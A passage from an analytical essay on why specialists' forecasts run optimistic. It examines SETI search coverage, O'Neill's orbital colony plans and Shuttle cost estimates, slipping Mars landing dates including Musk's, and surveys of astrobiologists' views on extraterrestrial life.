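Searches have grown quickly since then. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (Cowing, 2026) describes how Breakthrough Listen, a private programme that began in 2015 with $100 million committed over ten years, has added equipment to telescopes around the world so that it can search while other astronomers observe. At the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa, it has processed more than 1.2 million pointings since 2022, though these include repeat visits to the same targets, according to Breakthrough Listen's *Scaling Up the Search with MeerKAT*. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) looked for powerful transmitters in a survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. Cooper (2026), in *Are aliens running out of places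 to hide?*, reports that astronomers may already have scanned millions more stars than they thought.

Shostak's 2004 paper projected that the number of stars searched would grow from 1,000 to about 2 million by 2026. The actual number may not be far behind, but many of the searches could detect only very strong signals or covered a narrow band of frequencies. The usual benchmark is the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which was the most powerful transmitter on Earth until it was destroyed. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) reports that a new search with the Allen Telescope Array could detect a similar transmitter out to 32 to 79 light years. Shostak estimated that the nearest civilisation is at least 200 light years away, which is beyond that range.

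### Why silence barely moves believers

When Breakthrough Listen found nothing around 1,300 stars in 2019, Danny Price, one of its astronomers, told reporters he was "certainly not giving up hope" because there were so many more stars to look at (Taipei Times, 2019). Shostak (2019) called SETI "a numbers game". After about three decades of searching, he said in Modern CTO's *Thinking Bigger About Life & the Universe with Seth Shostak* that it would "truly surprise" him if there were no aliens.

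This looks like stubbornness, but the arithmetic partly supports it. Margot's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has examined more than 70,000 stars and found about 100 million signals, all of them human. When a search of n stars finds nothing, the largest fraction of stars that could still have a detectable transmitter, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n.

Margot's upper limit on the fraction of stars within 20,000 light years that have a transmitter is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a search of about 50,000 stars after allowing for signals that the software would miss. At that limit, 100 billion stars could still have 6.3 million transmitters, more than Sagan estimated. The limit covers only transmitters that are at least 2,000 times as powerful as Arecibo's and always pointed at us.

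Suppose someone thinks that Sagan's million civilisations and an empty galaxy are equally likely, and that all the civilisations have such transmitters. If Sagan is right, a search of 50,000 stars still had about a 60% chance of finding nothing, so the silence should lower this person's confidence in his figure from 50% to about 38%. If the alternative to an empty galaxy is Drake's 10,000 civilisations, the same search had a 99.5% chance of finding nothing even if Drake is right, and confidence in his figure should fall only from 50% to 49.9%. Ruling out Sagan's figure would take a search of about 300,000 stars, and ruling out Drake's about 30 million. Sandberg and colleagues similarly found that silence from 1,000 stars raised their probability of an empty galaxy only from 52% to 53%.

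The absence of aliens that should be easy to see is harder to dismiss. According to Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues call civilisations "loud" if they spread quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age. When Sandberg and colleagues took account of the lack of any sign of settlement, their probability that N is below 1 rose to 99.6%.

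Shostak compares this argument to looking into his garden, seeing no bears and concluding that bears don't exist. Wright and colleagues add that most places on Earth show no obvious trace of humans, although people can reach almost anywhere in days, and that astronomers have hardly searched the solar system for alien machines. These replies weaken the argument from the absence of aliens here, especially if visitors don't settle permanently. They are less convincing if there are a million civilisations, because every one would have to avoid spreading in a way we would notice.

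Some searchers also defend optimism for its own sake. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has bet $1,000 on a discovery by 2030, argues in Skeptic that life is sometimes "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimism might attract money and people to a search, as it might to a fusion programme, but it can't affect whether there is a transmitter around another star.

Anyone who compares the search so far to a drinking glass dipped in the ocean has to give up a confident date for detection. If astronomers have examined so little that decades of silence mean almost nothing, they can expect a detection within two dozen years only if the search speeds up enormously or signals are very common. Shostak accepts that his forecast could count against his beliefs. He wrote in 2009 that if nobody finds a signal within a generation, "there is something very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions." But if the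 date passes without a signal, he could keep those assumptions by blaming a shortage of money or a slower search. To test them fairly, he would have to say in advance how many stars astronomers must search, and how sensitively, before silence counts against them.

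## Space settlement: O'Neill's orbital colonies

In 1974 Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton University, published a plan that could put 10,000 people in a rotating space colony by 1988, but nobody has begun to build one. Like the fusion planners of 1976, O'Neill made his dates conditional on funding that never came. But his budget relied on NASA's forecast of the Space Shuttle's flight costs, and the government did pay for the Shuttle, so that part of the plan can be checked.

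### The plan of 1974

O'Neill reached the last rounds of NASA's astronaut selection in 1967 and was crushed when he was rejected, according to Michaud (1986) in *Reaching for the High Frontier*. Two years later he asked his first-year physics students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Their calculations suggested that a steel shell several miles across could hold soil, air and a town.

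The shell would spin, so that its inner wall pressed on people's feet as the ground does. At radius R and rotation period T, the wall's acceleration is

4π²R / T².

The largest design had a radius of 3,200 metres and turned once every 114 seconds, which gives an acceleration of 9.7 metres per second squared, close to Earth's gravity. Outside mirrors would reflect sunlight through long windows to create day and night.

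In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), O'Neill proposed taking 98% of the first colony's mass from the Moon, because launching half a million tons from Earth would have cost far too much. Escaping the Moon takes less than 5% of the energy needed to escape Earth. An electric track several miles long, later called a mass driver, would throw 9 kilograms of lunar material into space every second. Workers would collect it at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where an object can stay without using fuel. If the track ran a quarter of the time, it would deliver roughly 400,000 tons in six years, most of what the colony needed.

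| Colony | Length of cylinder | Population | "Earliest estimated date" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 km | 10,000 | 1988 |
| Model 2 | 3.2 km | 100,000–200,000 | 1996 |
| Model 3 | 10 km | 200,000–2 million | 2002 |
| Model 4 | 32 km | 200,000–20 million | 2008 |

O'Neill estimated that Model 1 would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme had cost. He called the details "an existence proof of feasibility" and expected experts to improve on them.

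### What the dates meant

An earliest date is a weaker claim than a best guess. It assumes that work starts at once and nothing goes wrong, so missing it doesn't show that the forecaster was too hopeful about what would happen. O'Neill was offhand about the first date even in private circulation. In SSI's *Newsletter on Space Colonization* (1974), he told supporters that the late 1980s were perhaps "not, after all, completely unreasonable", and added that he preferred practicality to prophecy. He also reminded them that the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had guessed 2017 for the first orbital flight, 60 years too late.

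In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) still thought that the first colony could be in place before 1990 if work began immediately. But in less than two years, his date for the largest colonies had moved from 2008 to about 2025. The earlier date was when he thought engineers could build them, and the later one allowed for when colonies that large would be worth paying for.

His book *The High Frontier*, published later that year, contains a statement that is closer to a real forecast and fairer to judge him by. O'Neill disclaimed any prediction, but thought it "unlikely" that 30 years would pass without a community in space. That put the first one before about 2006, some 18 years after the earliest date in the 1974 table, and it was also wrong.

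### Selling sunlight to Earth

By 1975 O'Neill wanted the colonists to sell electricity to Earth. The engineer Peter Glaser had proposed large satellites that would collect sunlight and beam the energy down as microwaves. Launching them from Earth cost too much, so O'Neill suggested that the colonists build them from lunar material. Each colony would make two satellites a year and could build another colony in two years, until there were 16. On the fastest schedule, electricity sales would repay the whole investment with 10% interest in 24 years, and the benefits would be 2.7 times the costs.

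O'Neill claimed that a square metre in space receives ten times as much solar energy in a year as one in the most cloud-free parts of Arizona. This is more than double the true figure. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, and a good desert site averages about 0.3 over day, night and the seasons, so the ratio is about 4.5. The ratio is only 7.5 even when space is compared with the average for the Earth's whole surface, which is about 0.18 kilowatts per square metre.

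Some of the energy is lost on the way down. O'Neill cited tests in which 54% of the power survived transmission, which leaves

4.5 × 0.54 ≈ 2.4.

A collector in orbit would therefore deliver about 2.4 times as much energy as the same collector in a desert. The extra energy had to make up for the cost of the launches, the lunar mine, and the transmitter and receiver, as well as radiation damage to the equipment and the added cost of making anything in space.

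Power from orbit also has the advantage of being available at night. O'Neill pointed out that solar power on Earth suited only daytime demand, and he mainly wanted to undercut coal and nuclear plants. Buyers would pay extra for a steady supply, but probably not enough to make up for costs many times higher.

O'Neill's estimate of manufacturing costs was particularly weak. He assumed that a worker in space would produce 13 to 25 tons of goods a year, about the same as in heavy industry on Earth. But factories on Earth buy parts and materials from suppliers that employ millions of people and save money by producing on a huge scale. A colony of 10,000 people would have had to make most of its own parts and materials, importing only specialised parts from Earth.

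Meanwhile, the cost of solar cells on Earth halved about every five to seven years. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 2.4-fold advantage in six to nine years. Cheaper cells would also reduce the cost of a satellite, but not the cost of its launch or transmitter, which would then make up most of the total. From 1948 to 2018 the US government spent about $29 billion on research into all forms of renewable energy, far less than the $180 billion-plus in 2018 dollars that Model 1 alone would have cost by O'Neill's own estimate.

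### What the Shuttle was supposed to cost

O'Neill budgeted $425 a pound for freight from Earth to L5, slightly above the range of $190 to $400 that a NASA engineer and two Princeton colleagues had estimated for reusable rockets with the Shuttle's engines.

NASA expected the Shuttle itself to cost even less. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the programme, NASA's George Mueller set a goal in 1969 that amounted to $1 million to $2.5 million a flight. Law's *Where's My Orbital Habitat?* gives the later projection as $10 million. In 1973 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed estimates that assumed 581 flights.

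| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per flight | $10 million | about $1.5 billion |
| Flights per year | 50 | 9 at most |
| Total flights | 581 | 135 |

The first row exaggerates the error because it isn't adjusted for inflation, which raised prices about fivefold, and because the $1.5 billion includes the cost of developing the Shuttle. *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates* reports a fairer figure from a 2005 tally by Roger Pielke, a policy researcher at the University of Colorado. He found that a flight had cost about $750 million over the latest five years of operations, which is about $160 million in 1972 dollars, or 16 times the forecast.

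The small number of flights explains only part of this. The whole programme cost $196 billion, so even if NASA had flown all 581 missions for the same money, each would have cost over $60 million in 1972 dollars.

Pielke calculated an average cost of $1.3 billion a flight over the programme's life. With a full load of 65,000 pounds, that comes to about $4,300 a pound in 1972 dollars, ten times O'Neill's price, and covers transport only to low orbit. Transport made up $17.3 billion of the $31 billion budget for Model 1. At ten times the transport price, the colony would have cost about $186 billion.

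NASA had a strong reason to forecast a cheap Shuttle, since it was asking Congress to pay for one. In *Space Shuttle*, NASA's 1972 case for the project, the agency's head called the Shuttle the only meaningful new programme of human spaceflight possible "on a modest budget". Anyone who used NASA's figures therefore took on a bias from its need to win funding, whatever their own outlook.

### The specialists O'Neill consulted

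In an appendix to *The High Frontier*, O'Neill reported that he had asked specialists about his numbers. All of them, he wrote, felt strongly that the critical figures, including launch costs, the mass driver's performance and the mass of the lunar power plant, were "too conservative and could be improved substantially without great technical risk".

Deference to NASA is enough to explain optimism about launch costs. At $10 million a flight, the Shuttle would have carried a pound to low orbit for about $150. A specialist who believed that figure could honestly think $425 a pound to L5 was too cautious, even without any enthusiasm for colonies.

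Deference doesn't explain the specialists' opinion of the power plant. In the 1974 plan and again in early 1976, O'Neill assumed 10 kilograms of equipment per kilowatt. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which estimated the project's cost independently in 1975, assumed 100. If the book kept O'Neill's figure, the specialists thought it was too cautious even though it was a tenth of Marshall's. Marshall estimated that the whole colony would cost $200 billion, then revised this to $140 billion. O'Neill's own estimate at the time was $33 billion, though he gave $100 billion as the best available figure.

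O'Neill's way of finding collaborators probably introduced selection bias. In the 1974 newsletter, he was pleased that publicity had led space technology professionals to write in and offer help. People who thought the idea absurd had little reason to write. Mark Hopkins, an economics student who had spent his school years hoping to discover faster-than-light travel, telephoned O'Neill to ask how he would pay for the colonies. Hopkins ended up doing most of the economic work at a NASA-sponsored summer study in 1975. Michaud writes that most outside observers found the team's economics optimistic.

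So both explanations probably apply, but to different numbers. The mass driver may not need either explanation. Specialists could calculate its performance from physics, and in 1977 O'Neill and the engineer Henry Kolm led a group that built a working model.

Some people outside O'Neill's circle were also confident. The astronomer Carl Sagan told Congress in 1975 that the engineering seemed "perfectly well worked out". *Brief History of the L5 Society* (Brandt-Erichsen, 1994) quotes John Yardley, then in charge of space flight at NASA, as saying in 1976 that inhabiting L5 would be "a cinch", and that 10,000 people could live there by 1990 with enough public support. Neither man worked on colonies, but both had chosen space-related careers, so their views are a poor substitute for those of a neutral panel.

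Not everyone who wanted colonies agreed with O'Neill's route to them. Philip Chapman, a former astronaut who worked on power satellites, reviewed the book for Physics Today in 1978. In *There is nowhere to go but up and out*, he argued that humanity had to expand into space, but thought that insisting on a lunar mine first would make the programme too big for a sceptical Congress to fund. He later became president of the L5 Society.

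### The L5 Society

Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, Arizona, founded the L5 Society in August 1975 after reading O'Neill's article. Its declared aim was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. Michaud reports that it had 126 members that November and about 9,500 by 1984.

The early members included aerospace engineers, environmentalists, science fiction readers and followers of the psychologist Timothy Leary. Many expected to go themselves. A 1983 survey in Michaud's *The New Demographics of Space* (1986) found that 86% of members were male and 71% had degrees. The largest occupational group, 18%, worked with computers. In a sister organisation, the National Space Institute, 98% of those surveyed reported a lifelong interest in space but only 15% were directly involved in the space programme, so their enthusiasm evidently came before any professional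 knowledge.

O'Neill took some encouragement from supporters of this kind. In 1976 he reported that the letters he received favoured colonies by 100 to 1. A national survey in 1974 had found that 61% of Americans thought the country spent too much on space and 7.4% thought it spent too little. The survey asked about spending rather than colonies, but the people who wrote to O'Neill were clearly not typical.

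Eric Drexler, later the main advocate of molecular assemblers, was one of the most active board members. O'Neill had employed him in the summer of 1974, when Drexler was a student. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, also lobbied for the society. Hopeful forecasts about nanotechnology and space settlement came partly from the same people, so they shouldn't count as two independent cases.

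The society's one political success was its 1979 campaign against a United Nations treaty that it feared would discourage mining on the Moon. The United States never signed the treaty, but Michaud thinks members of Congress opposed it mostly because of its likely effect on seabed mining.

Its campaign for government money to study power satellites failed. The Department of Energy had spent about $25 million on the studies, but President Carter's January 1980 budget left out the next $5.5 million. Hopkins organised 500 to 700 volunteers to telephone other members, who then called or wrote to Washington. Brandt-Erichsen, who helped to run this network, recalls that one senator changed his vote after a week of constant calls. The supporters won in the committees that authorise spending, but a House appropriations subcommittee refused to provide the money.

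Outside reviews then went against the satellites. The Department of Energy concluded that they might be an option after 2000, but that other sources of electricity looked adequate. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against spending anything on development for a decade. NASA had already stopped supporting O'Neill's research in 1979, after Senator William Proxmire attacked it as a "nutty fantasy". Law argues that the agency was willing to sacrifice the research to protect the Shuttle.

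Afterwards the society turned to nearer-term goals such as a space station, and its publications mentioned colonies less and less. In 1987 it merged with the National Space Institute. The Space Review's *Yesterday's Future* (2026) attributes the movement's failure mainly to a lack of appeal, since its advocates never explained why ordinary people would rather live in orbit than on Earth.

### What held up

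Keith Cooper's *How one scientist's wide-eyed dream of giant space cities was crushed by reality* finds nothing physically impossible in O'Neill's designs. Even the smallest colony would turn only about three times a minute, which most people can tolerate. Cooper thinks a self-sustaining ecosystem may be the hardest part, because soil on Earth developed over millions of years and the builders would have to get its chemistry right by trial and error. O'Neill had treated farming in space as easier than farming on Earth, with ideal weather and no pests.

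Launch costs did eventually fall. O'Neill's $425 a pound is about $5,800 a kilogram in 2020 dollars. By 2020 SpaceX and its competitors had cut the price of reaching low orbit to between $1,000 and $3,000 a kilogram, and reaching L5 would cost a few times as much. Rockets can therefore roughly match the price he expected for the 1980s, more than thirty years late. Cheaper launches have put thousands of communications satellites in orbit but have not led to a lunar mine or an orbital colony, so the Shuttle's failure can't have been the only obstacle. Meanwhile, solar panels on Earth have become far cheaper, and the colonists would now have to compete with them.

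## Space settlement: dated plans for Mars

O'Neill wanted people to live in orbit, but most advocates of space settlement have preferred Mars. Since 1969 they have proposed landing people there in 1982, 1999, 2019 and 2023, among other dates, and nobody has gone. SpaceX, the company with the most ambitious plans today, has missed its own dates for Mars too. But it correctly expected to land and reuse rocket boosters when much of the industry doubted it.

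### Plans from 1954 to 2012

| Forecaster and year | People on Mars | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wernher von Braun, 1954 | 2054 or later | more knowledge of spaceflight | still open |
| von Braun, 1969 | 1982 | nuclear rockets and generous budgets | government cancelled the rocket engine in 1973 |
| Space Task Group, 1969 | 1983 or 1986 | depended on the budget chosen | President Nixon approved only the Shuttle |
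| President George H. W. Bush, 1990 | by 2019 | funding from Congress | Congress refused |
| Robert Zubrin and David Baker, 1990 | 1999 | a prompt decision to start | nobody funded it |
| Mars One, 2012 | 2023 | $6 billion, largely from television rights | bankrupt in 2019 |

The oldest of these forecasts is the most cautious. Wernher von Braun, the German-American rocket engineer, had already designed an expedition of 70 people in ten ships when he wrote in *Collier's* magazine in 1954 that people wouldn't be ready for Mars for "a century or more". In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, he proposed a 1982 Mars landing to the Space Task Group, a committee planning what NASA should do next. His new date was at least 72 years earlier than the one he had given 15 years before, a slip rate of −4.8. The success of Apollo and the assumption that its funding would continue probably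 explain the change. His enthusiasm doesn't explain it, because he was devoted to Mars throughout.

Bush's deadline was the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. NASA's plan for meeting it included a Moon base and was estimated to cost about $500 billion over two or three decades. The plan did not get the funding it depended on, largely because of that cost.

Zubrin and Baker, engineers at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, designed a much cheaper mission called Mars Direct. An uncrewed ship would land first and make fuel for the return journey by combining hydrogen from Earth with carbon dioxide from the Martian air. The crew would leave Earth about two years later, once the tanks were full. In 2011 Zubrin argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that people could still reach Mars "in this decade", which gives a slip rate of

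(2020 − 1999) / (2011 − 1990) = 1.

This isn't evidence that he was too optimistic. If a project needs nine years and nobody starts it, an accurate forecast will always put its completion nine years away.

Mars One, a Dutch organisation, did set out to raise the money itself. It planned to send four people to Mars to stay, with more to follow. Between 2012 and 2016 its date for the first landing moved from 2023 to 2032, a slip rate of about 2. In 2014 Sydney Do and colleagues at MIT simulated the colony and found that somebody would die after about 68 days. The crops would produce too much oxygen, and venting it would also lose the nitrogen that maintained the air pressure. Mars One answered that it could remove oxygen separately, but nobody had built such a system for use in space. Outsiders could therefore find serious problems with the plan from its published details, years before the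 original 2023 landing date.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX in 2002, has given dates in interviews, speeches and social media posts.

| Year of forecast | Uncrewed landing | People on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | 2021 at best, 2026–2031 at worst |
| 2016 | 2018 | 2025 |
| 2017 | 2022 | 2024 (departure) |
| 2020 | | 2026, or 2024 with luck |
| 2022 | | 2029 |
| 2024 | 2026 (departure) | 2028 (departure) |
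| 2025 | 2026 (departure) | 2029, but more likely 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2031–2033 (departure) | |
| December 2026 | 2031–2032 | |

The latest forecast comes from IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool. Musk thought SpaceX's Starship rocket would probably land on Mars within five to six years, without a crew because SpaceX must first show that the landing system is reliable. Between 2017 and 2026, the date for an uncrewed landing moved from 2022 to about 2032, a slip rate of 1.1. The new date is later than the worst case Musk gave in 2011 for landing people.

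The date for landing people slipped more slowly, from 2025 in the 2016 forecast to 2031 in the 2025 forecast, or about 0.7 years per year. Musk kept it from slipping further by cutting the time allowed to learn from the first uncrewed landing before people landed, from seven years in 2016 to only about two by 2024.

A lack of money can't explain much of this delay. SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 alone, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. In September 2019 Musk hoped Starship would reach orbit within six months. It first did so exactly seven years later, on 28 September 2026, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026), and SpaceX cut that flight short for safety. Starship also has to refuel in orbit before it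 can go to the Moon or Mars, which means transferring extremely cold liquids between ships in weightlessness. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, reports that Starship still has major capabilities to demonstrate.

Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so a rocket that is one month late may arrive two years late. Musk gave this as a reason for shifting SpaceX's focus from Mars to the Moon in February 2026. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes him as saying that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, but that one on Mars would take more than twenty. A year earlier he had called the Moon "a distraction", according to *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City*.

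The Moon dates are slipping too. In February 2026 SpaceX told investors to expect an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. By December Musk hoped for one in 2028 and saw a good chance of landing people by the end of that year. The uncrewed date slipped 10 to 21 months over those ten months, a slip rate of about 1 to 2 months per month.

As with Shostak's dates, hopeful newcomers can't have caused the slip. The planning fallacy fits better, because Musk is forecasting his own project. He may also use early dates to motivate his engineers or attract investors. The prospectus for the share sale is a partial check, since a company can be sued for misleading investors. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, reports that the prospectus gave no timeline for Mars because the technologies were new and unproven. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not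 be commercially viable* (2026) calls the company's warnings far more cautious than Musk's public statements. But securities law requires companies to list risks, so even a company that sincerely expected to succeed would have listed them.

### What a settlement needs

A landing could succeed with a few people, a stock of food and a ship home, but a self-sustaining city, by Musk's test, would have to survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. He has usually said this would take about a million people, and SpaceX's board has adopted the same number. According to Gioino, Musk will receive a billion extra shares only if the company reaches certain market values and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people.

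The Spectator calculates that moving a million people in 25 years, 100 to a ship, would take about one launch a day. Because of the 26-month interval between launch windows, the ships would have to leave in about a dozen fleets of nearly 900. If each ship also needed ten launches to refuel it, SpaceX would have to make about 4,400 launches a year even without carrying cargo, 26 times as many as in 2025.

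The settlers would then need to recycle almost everything. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth. In the best-known test of a closed system, eight people spent two years from 1991 sealed inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% before the managers pumped more in. Chinese volunteers did better in 2017 and 2018, when teams of four took turns in a sealed laboratory in Beijing for 370 days and recycled about 98% of their materials. They still relied on electricity and equipment from outside.

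Radiation is easier to deal with, at least indoors. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career, which an unprotected person would reach in

600 / 0.67 ≈ 900 days,

or about two and a half years. A few metres of soil would block most of it, so settlers could live underground, but nobody has dug a shelter on another planet.

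Industry on Mars has barely begun. An experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. It worked as designed, and a larger version could supply a crew. A city without imports would also have to make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts, and the machines that make them. A shortage of any essential item could end the settlement.

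Reproduction is the least tested requirement. No mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos on the space station for four days, and the embryos developed fairly normally. But four days covers only the first stage of pregnancy, and the station is nearly weightless, while gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether children could grow up healthy on Mars. Even if engineers built everything on time, biologists would need decades to follow animals, and eventually people, through several generations.

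### Two sympathisers who changed their minds

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts who expected settlements fairly soon. After about four years of reading and interviews, they concluded that settlement in the near future was unlikely and probably unwise. They don't argue that it is impossible, but they favor decades of research on reproduction and closed ecosystems, followed by sending a large group, over starting with a small outpost whose children would be experimental subjects.

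The Weinersmiths also worry about law and war. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it is vague about what companies may do with the resources they find. Good sites with ice and sunlight are scarce, so the Weinersmiths think a rush to settle could increase conflict between nuclear powers.

They reject Musk's main argument, that a city on Mars would preserve humanity if a disaster struck the Earth. They argue that even after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, the Earth would have air, water and normal gravity, and would be easier to live on than Mars. This is a strong objection to Mars as a refuge for the next century, but it is weaker against a city that already sustains itself, because such a city could survive a disaster that destroyed every shelter on Earth.

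Neither of the Weinersmiths had a career in space settlement to lose, so they were unusually free to follow the evidence. Their change of mind fits the selection model, but they are only two people, and they mostly found that nobody knows the answers. Not knowing how low gravity affects pregnancy is a good reason to distrust an early date for a Mars city, but it doesn't show that pregnancy there would go badly.

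### The forecast that came true

In 2011 Musk announced that SpaceX would try to make its Falcon 9 rocket reusable by flying the stages back to a soft landing. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leading commercial launch company, told a conference that SpaceX was selling a dream. Competitors who doubted the plan were specialists too, and they had a commercial interest in single-use rockets.

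SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. By March 2026, according to SpaceX, over 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches had used a rocket that had flown before, and it had reflown one booster 34 times. The 2011 plan also included reusing the upper stage, but SpaceX never recovered one.

The timing was fairly accurate as well. In October 2014 Musk gave an 80 to 90% chance that one of the flights in the next year would land and be fit to fly again. The first successful landing came 14 months later.

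SpaceX could practise booster landings more cheaply than Mars landings, because customers were already paying for each launch and the booster would otherwise have fallen into the sea. After a failed landing, the engineers could try again within weeks or months. A failed landing on Mars would destroy the whole ship and its cargo, and the next attempt might have to wait 26 months. According to Musk, ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, which allows about 79 attempts in the same time.

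The boosters also needed fewer new inventions than a Mars city does. An American test rocket, the DC-X, had taken off and landed upright in 1993, so engineers knew that such a landing was possible, though not whether it would work from the edge of space. SpaceX controlled nearly all of the remaining work, and each reused booster saved it money immediately. A Mars city depends on biology that nobody has tested, and it has no obvious customers until it exists.

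Musk made both forecasts, so enthusiasm doesn't distinguish them. He has often recalled giving SpaceX less than a 10% chance of success when he founded it. If he remembers correctly, he joined the industry because he valued the goal, not because he thought success was likely, and someone who enters for that reason needn't start with an optimistic forecast.

People remember SpaceX's reusable boosters because they worked. Kistler Aerospace and Rotary Rocket promised reusable rockets in the 1990s, and both ran out of money before reaching orbit. Counting only SpaceX would make bold forecasts about rockets look more reliable than they were.

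Even among SpaceX's successes, delays have varied too much to provide a standard correction for its Mars dates. The first booster landing took about 1.2 times as long as forecast. Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket that Musk promised for 2013 and launched in 2018, took over three times as long as forecast, and Starship's first orbit took at least 14 times as long.

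## Surveys that compare specialists with other scientists

Some surveys have asked specialists and other scientists the same question. This tests for selection more directly than a missed forecast date, which shows that specialists were wrong but not whether other scientists would have done better. Selection should make specialists more optimistic than scientists outside their field, and a survey should be able to detect that difference long before any forecast date passes.

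### Whether life exists beyond Earth

In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) compared astrobiologists, who study how life begins and where else it might exist, with other scientists. In February 2024 they emailed 1,176 astrobiologists and 1,397 scientists from other fields, asking how strongly they agreed that at least basic extraterrestrial life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe.

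| | Astrobiologists | Other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Replied | 521 (44.6%) | 534 (38.2%) |
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Strongly disagreed | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The astrobiologists agreed slightly less often than the other scientists. If believers were much more likely to become astrobiologists, they should have agreed more often. With samples of this size, chance could move the difference by about four percentage points either way, so the astrobiologists' true rate of agreement could be a couple of points higher than the other scientists'. It is probably not ten points higher, unless the people who replied were unrepresentative.

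Sceptics seem to be scarcer inside the field. Based on the percentages, about 2 astrobiologists and 13 other scientists strongly disagreed, a statistically significant difference. Vickers and colleagues tentatively conclude that astrobiologists are less likely to disagree with the statement but no more likely to agree with it. If a field has few firm sceptics to begin with, losing most of them has little effect on its average opinion. Without 11 of the 13 who strongly disagreed, agreement among the other scientists would have risen only from 88.4% to 90.2%.

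The question could reveal little selection bias, though. In the model of how people enter a field, the bias depends on how much they disagree beforehand, and nearly nine in ten outsiders already agreed. Opinions differed more about complex life, which 67.4% of astrobiologists thought likely to exist, and about intelligent life, which 58.2% thought likely, while 10.2% disagreed. But Vickers and colleagues asked only astrobiologists those two questions, so their answers can't be compared with those of other scientists.

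Very few of the astrobiologists surveyed had careers that assume life exists elsewhere, as Vickers and colleagues point out. Many worked on the origin of life on Earth. Vickers and colleagues had recruited them mainly from people who had published in three journals or spoken at a conference. A survey of SETI researchers might have found a larger effect.

Among the other scientists, biologists and physicists gave much the same answers to the question about basic life, even though one might expect biologists to be more doubtful, since they know how many steps evolution had to take.

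The survey also asked only whether life exists, not when anyone will detect it, so it doesn't test forecasts like Shostak's.

### Whether anyone has found it

*Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6.6% of the 496 astrobiologists who replied agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, while 65.3% disagreed and 28% were neutral. The survey began eight days after a team using the James Webb Space Telescope reported, in April 2025, possible signs there of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things. The result is relevant to selection bias because people who expect life to exist might be too ready to believe that somebody has found it.

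In September 2025 NASA announced a possible trace of ancient life in a Martian rock. A survey using the same method found more support for this claim than for the earlier one, with 15.1% of 424 astrobiologists agreeing that scientists had probably discovered life and 44.6% disagreeing. Most astrobiologists believe that life exists elsewhere, but few accepted either claim to have found it.

Vickers and colleagues converted the answers into probabilities and got averages of 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for the rock. These averages are probably too high because they count every neutral answer as a 50% probability, although some people choose "neutral" to avoid speculating. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%.

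Neither survey included outsiders, so neither shows whether astrobiologists were more or less credulous than other scientists. Scientists are also used to doubting each other's discoveries, and wrongly announcing one is embarrassing. A forecast for twenty years ahead is much less likely to embarrass them, so astrobiologists could be strict about evidence and still forecast dates that are too early.

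### Specialists' dates in Delphi surveys

Governments have often used Delphi surveys to ask experts when new technologies will arrive. Respondents answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. They usually also rate their own expertise on each topic, so researchers can compare the specialists' dates with everyone else's.

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy (2002) examined a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. He found that the more people thought they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than academics or officials. The business respondents were especially hopeful that the innovation would be realised, that it would be truly new and that their country could lead in exploiting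 it.

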